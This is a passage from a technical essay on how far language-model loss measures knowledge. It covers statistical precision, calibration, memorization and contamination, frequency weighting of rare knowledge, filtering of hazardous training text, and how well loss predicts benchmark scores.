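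Over ten such contexts, the worse model has the lower total loss about 5% of the time, and over a hundred, about once in a million. The contexts can all be different, since the test only adds up losses. So the average loss on a large sample ranks models reliably, even though the loss on a single token does not.

### How precise is a measured loss?

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats. The average loss over a million tokens then has a standard error of 0.003 nats, and a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.006 nats.

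That is too optimistic, because tokens come in documents and some documents are harder to predict than others. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that the differences between each token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text are uncorrelated, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. The noise from an author's choice of words therefore averages out over the tokens of a document, but the noise from the document's difficulty does not, because it affects all of them.

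The remedy is to treat each document as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for question-based tests. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. The same method works for loss. If the million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and the documents' average losses have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, the standard error is 0.4/√1,000, or 0.013 nats, which is four times the naive figure.

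Comparing two models on the same documents recovers most of the lost precision. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between their losses across documents. If the models are scored on separate samples, r is zero and the standard error is 0.018 nats. On the same documents with a correlation of 0.99, it is 0.0018. A difference of 0.01 nats would be lost in the noise in the first case and more than five standard errors in the second. A very high correlation is plausible for loss, since a document full of unusual names or surprising turns is hard for every model.

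Loss is unusually precise for a measure of AI performance. A model that solves half of a set of 164 problems has a standard error of 4 percentage points, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), and comparing two models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers only lowers this to 1 or 2. Part of this noise arises because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The probability a model gives to a token doesn't vary this way, so Miller recommends scoring probabilities instead of sampled answers wherever the test allows it.

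### Several answers instead of one

A direct way to learn more about a single context is to collect continuations of it from several people. The share of people who chose each word then replaces its true probability in the cross-entropy. A target that spreads probability over several options is called a soft target. In the example with two equally likely continuations, a soft target of 0.5 and 0.5 gives the two models losses of 0.69 and 1.20 nats, so one context is enough to rank them correctly.

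Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, compared words sampled from two models with people's guesses in the Provo Corpus. The corpus contains 55 short passages, and about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points. They measured the difference between the human and model distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences in each word's probability, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. They then trained the models further on part of the corpus and tested them on the rest.

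| Further training | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| On the word in the original passage | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| On the most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| On all the guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One group of people compared with another | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on the original word made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the extra answers and not from familiarity with the passages. For GPT-2, the most common guess alone gave nearly all of the benefit. Much of the human figure of 0.443 may be sampling noise, because two small groups will often name different words even if they come from the same population. Those groups split about 40 answers between them, while the comparison with a model used about 40 on each side, so a perfect model should score somewhat below 0.443.

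An earlier study, *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024), found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT all reproduced the variation in people's next-word choices poorly. The standard check, expected calibration error, failed to show this. It compares a model's confidence with how often its predictions are correct, averaged over many contexts, so it can be low even when the probabilities in individual contexts are wrong.

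Readers who guess the next word tend to choose something obvious, while the author knew what they wanted to say. A model that matched the readers perfectly might well have a higher loss on the passages themselves, so these results don't measure reducible loss.

Soft targets can also come from a larger teacher model. Scheibner and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B partly on the predictions of two larger Llama models. A teacher gives a full distribution at every position, and its entropy is easy to calculate, so the student's lowest possible loss is known exactly. However, this is the lowest loss for imitating the teacher, which may itself be wrong about the text. If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two equally likely continuations, a student that copies it has zero divergence from the teacher but a divergence of 0.02 nats from the true distribution.

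### Comparing the loss with the model's own entropy

Comparing a model's loss with the average entropy of its predictions is another check that needs only one continuation per context. The entropy of a prediction is the loss the model would have on average if its probabilities were correct. A loss above the average entropy is a sign of overconfidence, and a loss below it is a sign of underconfidence. Mudireddy and colleagues prove that loss and average entropy converge on long texts that the model generated. A gap that persists over long human texts therefore shows that the model's distribution differs from the text's.

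Scheibner and colleagues compared average entropy with loss for their four models. With long contexts, the two agree closely in three of them. The fourth, Qwen3, has lower entropy but about the same loss as the others. The researchers note that entropy and loss would agree if the models approximated the true distribution very well, but that "this is not the only explanation."

A very poor model can pass, such as the earlier one that gave each of three tokens a probability of one third. A model that ignores context and always gives each word its overall frequency in the language can pass too. Its entropy and loss are equal, but both are very high.

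Training also pushes models towards equality regardless of how much they have learned. Suppose a model can multiply all its logits by a common factor, which makes every prediction sharper or flatter. From the gradient above, the best factor is the one at which

Σ (q(k) − p(k)) × logit(k)

averages zero over contexts. The average logit is then the same under the model's probabilities as under the text's. Since −log q(k) is minus the logit plus a term that is the same for every token in that context, the entropy equals the loss. A neural network can make this adjustment in its final layer, so any well-trained base model should come close to passing on text like its training data. The check can detect a model whose confidence is wrong overall, but it cannot measure the distance to the floor.

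*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) fed models their own output and measured how uncertain their predictions became. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the entropy of its own long generations was equivalent to a perplexity of 61.2. Small errors had led it into contexts unlike any in its training data, where it made further errors. Ordinary loss cannot show this, because it only scores predictions that follow human-written text.

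Larger models have not fixed the problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models of up to about 70 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and code. The gap between entropy and loss narrowed moderately with size on code, but very slowly on the articles and stories. At the rate their theory predicts for stories, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Developers can also make a model favour its likelier tokens or train it to follow instructions, but Cao and colleagues found that both raise the loss on human text while lowering the entropy. A change that makes a model's writing more coherent can therefore worsen its loss. This effect may also be why Qwen3 stood out, since Scheibner and colleagues describe it as a post-trained model.

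### Wrong answers with a low loss

Averaging over tokens can also hide a mistake that matters. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task with no randomness. The model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol, and must then copy the string exactly.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, the model is a transformer that reads from left to right and represents positions in a way that satisfies a technical condition, as most designs in use do. Second, it always outputs the likelier bit. Third, it can copy every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then, for every sufficiently large length, the model miscopies some other string of that length with an average loss barely above −log(1 − γ). If the model is completely certain when it copies the first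 string, its average loss on the miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof changes a single bit of the string that the model can copy. An earlier theorem implies that a transformer of this kind gives nearly the same output for two long inputs that differ in a small enough fraction of positions, so it writes the original bit instead of the changed one. The loss on that bit is large, but it has an upper limit because the proof assumes that no probability falls below a tiny minimum. Its contribution to the average loss over a long string is therefore negligible. If a model gives 999 correct bits a probability of 99.99% each and one correct bit 0.1%, its average loss is only 0.007 nats.

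Veličković and colleagues tested strings of zeros and strings of zeros ending in a 1, and saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The theorem proves that such failures exist, not that they are common, and a low loss on one string does not imply a low average over all strings. As they acknowledge, the problem comes more from averaging than from the logarithm. The share of correct bits in the example above is 99.9%, which is just as misleading for anyone who needs an exact copy.

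Their second argument does concern the logarithm. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its loss is

−a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.55 |

Model A has the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy. Model B is right more often, but its confident mistakes add heavily to its loss. At 99% confidence, it would need an accuracy of 89% to match A's loss. Model C is the most accurate, but it gives its predictions such low probability that being right reduces its loss only slightly.

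This is a flaw only if the goal is accuracy. A person who acts on the model's top answer should choose C, while one who bets according to its probabilities should choose A. In this simple setting, the conflict between loss and accuracy also disappears when each model's confidence equals its accuracy, because loss then falls steadily as accuracy rises above 50%.

To see how often the conflict arises in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, saving a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. One small model on one artificial task is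 limited evidence, but it suggests that loss ranks models much less reliably when the test data differ sharply from the training data.

### When the model has already seen the test

A model that has memorised a text can have a loss below the text's entropy. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested how much of 200 books 14 models had memorised. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average probability of 87.1% per token, or a loss of 0.14 nats. At a more typical loss of 1.9 nats per token, the probability of producing all 50 would be about 10⁻⁴¹. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had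 memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It reproduced the Harry Potter novel nearly word for word when given only the opening few words.

The loss on a memorised text can even fall below the model's own entropy. Mudireddy and colleagues found this with Llama 3.1 8B on an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, where the average entropy was only 0.11 bits per token. If a model gives its first choice a probability of 99% at every position, most of its entropy comes from the 1% left for other tokens. In a memorised text the first choice is right every time, so those other tokens never appear and the loss stays below the entropy. But on a recent magazine article, the loss was well above the entropy.

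Even a little leakage can distort an average. If 2% of the tokens in a test come from memorised passages, with a loss of 0.1 nats instead of 1.9, the measured loss drops by 0.036 nats. This is twenty times the standard error of the paired comparison above, and a larger sample with the same share of leaked text would not reduce it. Such overlap is easy to miss. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the sentences in a standard speech-recognition test also appear in the Pile, a text collection used to train many models. Those sentences make up about a millionth of the Pile.

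*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) provides the clearest evidence that leakage lowers measured loss. It compares models trained on web text with and without repeated passages. The models did about equally well on test passages that had no near-copy in the training data, but the model trained on the text with repeats had a clearly lower perplexity on passages that did.

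Other evidence is harder to interpret. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) found that LLaMA's compression of Wikipedia got sharply worse for text from after 2020, past the end of its training data. Llama 2's compression of Wikipedia got worse only gradually, even after its training data ended in September 2022. The study treats a sharp decline after the end of training data as confirmation of contamination, but later text also describes events that the training data could not have covered, which would raise the loss even if the model had memorised none of the earlier text.

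A low loss on a particular document is similarly weak evidence that the model has seen it. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested scores meant to detect training documents from their token probabilities, using statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. They searched the training data of one open model, OLMo 2, to see which of these documents it contained. The scores mostly reflected a document's date and type. Among documents of the same type from the same year, one widely used score could not separate those in the training data from those that were missing.

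It is safest to test on text that did not exist when the model was trained. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) scored 80 base models on 7,000 samples published in July 2026. Gemma 4 31B had the best overall result, with 0.73 bits per byte on English fiction, 0.60 on news and 0.25 on C++ code. But new publications can contain old text. A program released in July may include functions and licence notices that programmers have been copying for years, so memorization may partly explain the low figure for code.

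## What can a model learn without its average loss showing it?

Testing on new text keeps memorised passages out of the measurement, but the result is still an average in which every token has equal weight, so a comma counts as much as the dose of a drug. If a piece of knowledge lowers a model's loss by s nats on each of a fraction f of all tokens, learning it lowers the average loss by f × s, regardless of how important the knowledge is.

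Suppose a subject is so rare that a billion tokens of text contain only one passage about it, 200 tokens long. A model learns enough about the subject to save 2 nats per token on such passages, which makes the correct tokens about seven times as probable as before. The average loss falls by

200 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0000004 nats.

The paired comparison in the previous section, on a million test tokens, had a standard error of 0.0018 nats, about 4,500 times the gain. A sample of that size also has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a passage on the subject, and if it contains none, the measured gain is zero.

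Suppose that one token in 20 is a comma, a full stop or a line break, and that a model gets slightly better at predicting these tokens, lowering its loss on each by 0.02 nats. Its average loss falls by 0.001 nats, the same amount as if it had learned 2,500 of the rare subjects.

A subject that is rare in text can still come up often in training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At one passage per billion tokens, a rare subject would have come up 15,000 times during that training. A model can also learn from much less exposure. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), GPT-2 picked up basic French after training on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French.

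### Which tokens make up the loss

In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured how much each vocabulary entry contributed to the total loss of a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model on text from 100 large websites. About 5% of the entries, mostly very common ones, accounted for roughly half of the total. The model predicts common strings better than rare ones, but the common ones occur so often that their small losses add up to more. Some of this loss does reflect missing knowledge. For example, if a model wrongly predicts the name of a chemical and the next word is "the", the loss is recorded under "the".

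The loss is just as uneven across individual tokens. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. Larger models had near-zero loss on more tokens.

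In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on individual tokens during training. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on another 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on about 320,000 test tokens.

| Loss during the extra training | Share of test tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
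| Stayed high | 11% |

About a quarter of the tokens accounted for the improvement, and the model got worse on one token in eight, which the average loss didn't show. Lin and colleagues suspect that the tokens whose loss stayed high have high aleatoric uncertainty. This is a guess, because a model this small still has a lot to learn, and that could also explain the high loss.

They then tried training only on the tokens that seemed worth learning. A reference model, trained on half a billion tokens of good mathematical text, scored every token in the web pages. The main model trained only on the 60% of tokens where its own loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. This left out tokens on which both models had low loss and tokens on which both had high loss. The main model averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine sets of test questions, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same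 pages. Across saved copies of the model, lower loss on the selected tokens went with higher accuracy, but lower loss on the rejected ones did not.

Much of this gain probably came from the reference text, which included mathematics problems written by GPT models and so may have resembled the test questions. When the reference model was trained only on the same web pages as the main model, the method raised average accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. Which tokens are worth learning seems to depend heavily on what the model is for, and the average loss doesn't reflect that.

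### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud and colleagues have a theory of how a smooth average could hide sudden learning. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list, and that a model either has a piece or lacks it. Some pieces help on more tokens than others, and training picks up the most often useful ones first. Suppose the kth piece helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and every piece saves the same amount where it helps. A model with the first n pieces then has

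loss = a + c × n^(−α)

where a is the loss once the model has learned everything and c is a constant. Many small jumps therefore add up to a power law, the usual shape of a scaling law.

The theory works on an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues designed to fit it. The task has 500 puzzles, some much more frequent than others. Each puzzle asks whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contain an odd number of 1s. Small networks learned the puzzles at different times, each fairly suddenly, while their average loss fell smoothly.

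The evidence for real language is much weaker. On some tokens the loss drops at one particular model size, but on most it improves at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens draw on many pieces of knowledge, though Michaud and colleagues concede that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise. To try to find the pieces directly, they also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them. Many groups made sense, including one that involved continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least 0.2.

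If the theory is even roughly right, a single piece of knowledge has almost no effect on the average loss. The Pythia models' loss falls with model size with an exponent of 0.083. If α has that value, the millionth piece helps on about one token in 40 million. If it saves 2 nats each time, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.00000005 nats. Yet all the pieces after the millionth together help on about 30% of tokens. A developer could therefore use the average loss to estimate roughly how many pieces a model has learned, but could infer hardly anything about which rare ones it has learned. The theory also says that models learn skills in order of how often they help with prediction, regardless of how useful or dangerous those skills are.

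### Room for rare facts

A model needs very little storage for one rare subject. Morris and colleagues measured storage capacity by training small models, with up to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can only get its loss on the training strings below 11 bits per token by memorizing them. As the number of strings grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised this only slightly.

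The figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for artificial facts. In the example above, the model saves 400 nats, or 577 bits, on each passage about the rare subject. If the knowledge behind this saving takes up about 577 bits, it fits in between 160 and 740 of the model's billions of parameters.

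Total capacity is still limited, because the training text contains far more information than a model can hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, even if it saw each fact 100 times. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to rely more on general patterns. Since training rewards a lower average loss, we would expect a model to leave out the rarest facts first, and the additional knowledge in larger models to be mostly rare.

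### People as next-token predictors

Even a small language model can predict text better than people, who know far more in most ways that matter, so loss does not measure knowledge. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models using two online games. In the first, 60 people read web text one token at a time and guessed what came next. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in 2020, got 56% right on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven players who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, did about as well as the average player.

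The second game estimated people's loss. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens at every step, but people can compare two tokens at a time. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives to token x, and y is the token that really came next, then

h(y) = 1 ÷ Σ [h(x) ÷ h(y)]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The ratios alone are therefore enough to calculate h(y). Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 people for a few of these ratios in each of 120 contexts. They used the smallest version of GPT-2 to pick plausible alternatives, and weighted the answers to make up for the alternatives they had left out. People's estimated loss was higher than that of the small GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. Some of this may come from the game itself, since a player who understands a passage well but is bad at stating probabilities will get a high loss.

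Critics objected that the games were unfair to people. The players had at most a few hours of practice at a strange task, while the models had trained on billions of tokens. People may also predict words well during ordinary reading without being able to use those predictions when they guess deliberately. The tokens were unfamiliar too, and when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy narrowed considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a different point, that the models may have won partly because they store more general knowledge than people do.

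Some of the critics would estimate human loss indirectly, by working out how models' loss relates to their ability to read, write and do arithmetic, then finding the loss that corresponds to human ability. A 2017 study similarly had people rate how human various sentences seemed, fitted a curve relating several weak models' ratings to their perplexities, and extended it to the rating of human writing, which gave a perplexity of about 12. Shlegeris and colleagues reject this figure because the curve extends so far beyond the data. The method also assumes that people and models get their abilities in the same way, so that equal ability implies equal loss. People might be much better than a model at following what a writer means but much worse at guessing which synonym the writer will pick, and loss depends heavily on guessing synonyms.

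The unfairness objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions about how well brains predict text. It is a weaker defense of loss as a measure of knowledge, because GPT-2 predicts text well but writes much less coherently than people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing requires only one sensible continuation, whereas good prediction depends on assigning accurate probabilities to all the plausible ones, including differences that no reader would care about.

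### The last fractions of a bit

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, starts from similar arithmetic and reaches a much more optimistic view of loss. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern argues that a model first lowers its loss by learning simple regularities such as spelling, grammar and which words tend to go together. After that, it can improve only by learning to predict what those regularities leave open, such as whether a character who died in chapter two can speak in chapter nine. These things seldom decide the next word, so getting them right lowers the average loss by only a tiny fraction of a bit. But a model can't achieve that reduction without some grasp of what is going on, so the last small reductions in loss would require the deepest understanding.

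In the detective story from an earlier section, identifying the culprit among six suspects lowers the total loss by 2.6 bits. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that lowers the average loss by 0.000026 bits per token, though identifying the culprit may take more reasoning than predicting anything else in the book.

The argument is sound in the limit. The reducible loss is an average of divergences, none of which can be negative, so a model whose reducible loss is zero has the right probabilities on every subject in the text. But the guarantee weakens very quickly above zero. If δ is the reducible loss and f is the share of tokens that belong to a subject, then

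reducible loss per token on that subject ≤ δ ÷ f

For the rare subject above, f is 0.0000002. To be sure a model is within 0.1 nats of perfect on it, we would need a δ of at most 0.00000002 nats. Nobody knows the floor nearly that precisely. The two fits to the data of Hoffmann and colleagues give floors that differ by more than 0.1 nats, and a model 0.1 nats above the true floor could still be missing 250,000 subjects like this one.

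The last fractions of a bit of loss also include a great deal of trivia, such as a writer's preference for "large" over "big" and telephone numbers that appear on several pages. The same reduction in average loss could come from better reasoning or from knowing more of this trivia. Gwern is right that spelling and grammar alone can't reduce a model's loss very far, so a large enough drop on varied text does show that the model has learned a great deal, but not what it has learned.

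### Loss by domain

Measuring the loss separately on different kinds of text can show more than the average does. Paloma does this with 546 domains, including 100 discussion groups on Reddit and 100 programming languages. Magnusson and colleagues used it to compare six models with a billion parameters each, which differed only in their training text. The three trained only on general web pages had erratic results. One of them, trained on C4, reached a perplexity of 391,171 on a collection of scientific papers, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

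The same model had a perplexity of only 14 on a different collection of academic papers. The first collection contains a lot of LaTeX, code for typesetting formulas, and the filters that produced C4 had probably removed nearly all of it. The enormous perplexity on the first collection therefore reflects an unfamiliar format much more than ignorance of science. Magnusson and colleagues found a similar problem with posts from fringe internet forums, where perplexity depended mainly on length. It was high for short posts, which gave the model little context, and low for long threads.

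Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* documents a tool for routine comparisons of language models. Two models score the same documents, and the tool assigns each token's loss to the bytes it covers, so the models can use different tokenizers. The tool reports the difference in bits per byte for each slice of text and lists the documents with the worst results. It can also give a model a question and score only the answer. Because of possible contamination, the documentation advises treating surprising results as hypotheses until someone has checked where the text came from.

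Choosing which domains matter is harder than measuring the loss on them. In a preliminary check, Magnusson and colleagues found that lower loss on some collections of text correlated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. They conclude that a developer can't simply pick the domains where loss correlates with results on a favourite task and try to lower the loss on those.

### Filtering out hazardous text

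Frequency weighting matters most for safety when the rare knowledge is dangerous. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to text that would help someone make a biological weapon, and that one model's loss on such text is one nat lower than another's. This difference lowers its average loss by only 0.00001 nats.

Experiments that remove such text from the training data show how far a hazardous ability can change while general ability stays the same. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to dangerous biology and some without it. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same number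 of tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. The filtered models did no better than chance in the version of the test where the model scores each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no decline on general tests, which covered subjects from law and history to everyday physical reasoning. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text.

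The general tests were question tests, which are much too coarse to detect a small change in loss. The filter may well have raised the average loss on ordinary web text, because it removed 8% of documents, which is a lot, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. But most of any increase would come from the harmless biology and medicine that the filter also removed, so it would be a poor guide to the change in hazardous knowledge.

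The filtered models could still use facts that filtering had kept them from learning. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, they answered well. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore make up for much of what it never learned.

### Loss on expert text

Measuring loss on expert text from a hazardous field avoids most of the frequency problem. The rare subject in the first example makes up one token in 5 million, so learning about it changes the loss on passages about it 5 million times as much as it changes the general average. If the improvement varies between passages with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, 50 passages are enough to measure an average gain of 2 nats with a standard error of 0.07.

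Loss on expert text is also useful where question-based tests fail. Multiple-choice tests can be easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard version of their biology test, which has four options per question. Small models may also know too little to answer any of the questions. Rathi and Radford had this problem when they filtered medical text, as a stand-in for hazardous text, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Even without filtering, the smaller models did so badly on medical exams that the researchers could not tell from the scores whether the filter had worked, but they could tell from the models' loss on medical papers. They also measured loss on biology papers and on papers from unrelated fields to check that the filter had not damaged other knowledge.

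They expressed the size of the effect as the amount of computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers. For their largest model, removing individual medical tokens from the training text reduced this to about 1/7,000 of the computation they had used, while removing whole documents reduced it to about 1/30. The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, consistent with their loss on medical papers. Removing tokens slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

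A high loss does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Rathi and Radford also tested unlearning, which means training a finished model further to make it forget something. The unlearned model had a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models did. Yet at the largest model size, it needed only a thirteenth as much retraining to get back to normal as the model trained without medical tokens. It had evidently kept much of its medical knowledge but was not using it to predict text. An unfamiliar format, such as LaTeX, can also raise the loss.

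A low loss on expert text is stronger evidence, as long as the model has not memorised the text. But expert papers are still mostly ordinary prose, and a model can lower its loss on them by learning the standard phrases of scientific writing, so the frequency problem remains on a smaller scale. Rathi and Radford dealt with this by removing unrelated tokens from their test papers. Marin's option of scoring only the answer to a question has a similar effect.

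Knowing the facts in a field's papers is also not enough to do harm with them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their questions test factual knowledge, while a real threat may depend on other abilities, such as working with images or using software tools on a long task. Developers teach models much of this in post-training, and the base model's loss on expert text, or any other text, does not reflect what models learn there.

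## How well does loss predict performance on tasks?

Loss predicts test scores well when models share training data and the score is an average over many tasks. It predicts scores on single tasks much less reliably. The relation between loss and score can also change with the training data, the text used to measure loss, or the format of the questions.

Most of the tasks in this research are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or problems with known answers. Researchers usually test a base model by prompting it with a question, often after a few solved examples, and checking how it continues the text or which answer it assigns the highest probability.

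### Predicting a score in two steps

Before paying to train a large model, a developer can estimate how it will score by training several small models and extrapolating. Scores are hard to extrapolate directly because they often stay near chance as models grow and then rise quickly, so the usual method is to predict the loss first. The developer fits a scaling law to the small models' losses and uses it to predict the large model's loss. The developer then fits a curve relating loss to score in the small models and reads off the score at the predicted loss.

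That curve is usually S-shaped. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a form equivalent to

score = b + a ÷ (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, b + a is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness. L can be the average loss on general text. It can also be the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions.

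The second step works only if the large model lies on the same curve as the small ones, so that models with equal loss get equal scores. The small models must also cover enough of the curve to determine its shape. For example, on a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25% and the maximum is 100%. The first curve below has k = 6 and L₀ = 2.0, and the second has k = 4 and L₀ = 1.7.

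| Loss | Score on first curve | Score on second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| 2.8 | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| 2.6 | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 2.0 | 62.5% | 42.4% |

A laboratory whose best small model has a loss of 2.6 could not tell these curves apart, because a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Yet the curves' predictions for a loss of 2.0 differ by 20 points. Errors in the predicted loss add to the uncertainty. Where the first curve is steepest, an error of 0.02 nats shifts the predicted score by about 2 points.

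### The evidence from 2024

The best-known evidence that loss predicts task performance dates from 2024 and concerns models that developers have long since replaced. Huang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using models from different developers with different training data and tokenizers. They measured each model's bits per character on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with its scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Across 19 general-purpose models, the correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean scores rise in a perfectly straight line as loss falls.

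A correlation of −0.93 means that bits per character accounts for about 87% of the variation in scores. The straight-line prediction was typically off by 3.1 points, so two models with equal bits per character could easily score 4 points apart. Bits per character can therefore distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it cannot rank models with similar scores.

The correlation also depends on how well the text matches the task. It weakened to −0.62 when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on general web pages, and to −0.83 when they compared knowledge scores with loss on Python code. When the models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, the correlation was −0.93 for loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers, but −0.73 or −0.79 for loss on only one of the two.

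Alibaba's Qwen models were left out of the mathematics correlation because they had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training. They scored higher than their loss would predict. Excluding them was reasonable, but their scores show that a small amount of well-chosen training data can raise a score with little effect on the loss.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, controlled the training data instead. They trained 104 models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, and found that the average share of wrong answers on 17 benchmarks followed

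share wrong = ε − K × e^(−γ × loss)

where ε, K and γ are constants from the fit. With this formula, they predicted the results of their largest models from experiments that took a twentieth of the computation. For the model trained on a collection called RedPajama, the predicted average was within 0.05% of the true value. The predictions for the other two collections were off by 0.14% and 2.94%.

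Predictions were much less accurate for single benchmarks than for the average, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For the RedPajama model, the error was 5% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 26% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. For the model trained on C4, the HellaSwag error was 80%.

The 17 benchmarks were also a favourable selection. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which a model with only 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 points, which removed the tasks most likely to show a long flat stretch. Leaving the largest model out of the fit raised the error for the RedPajama average from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the smaller figure is probably partly luck.

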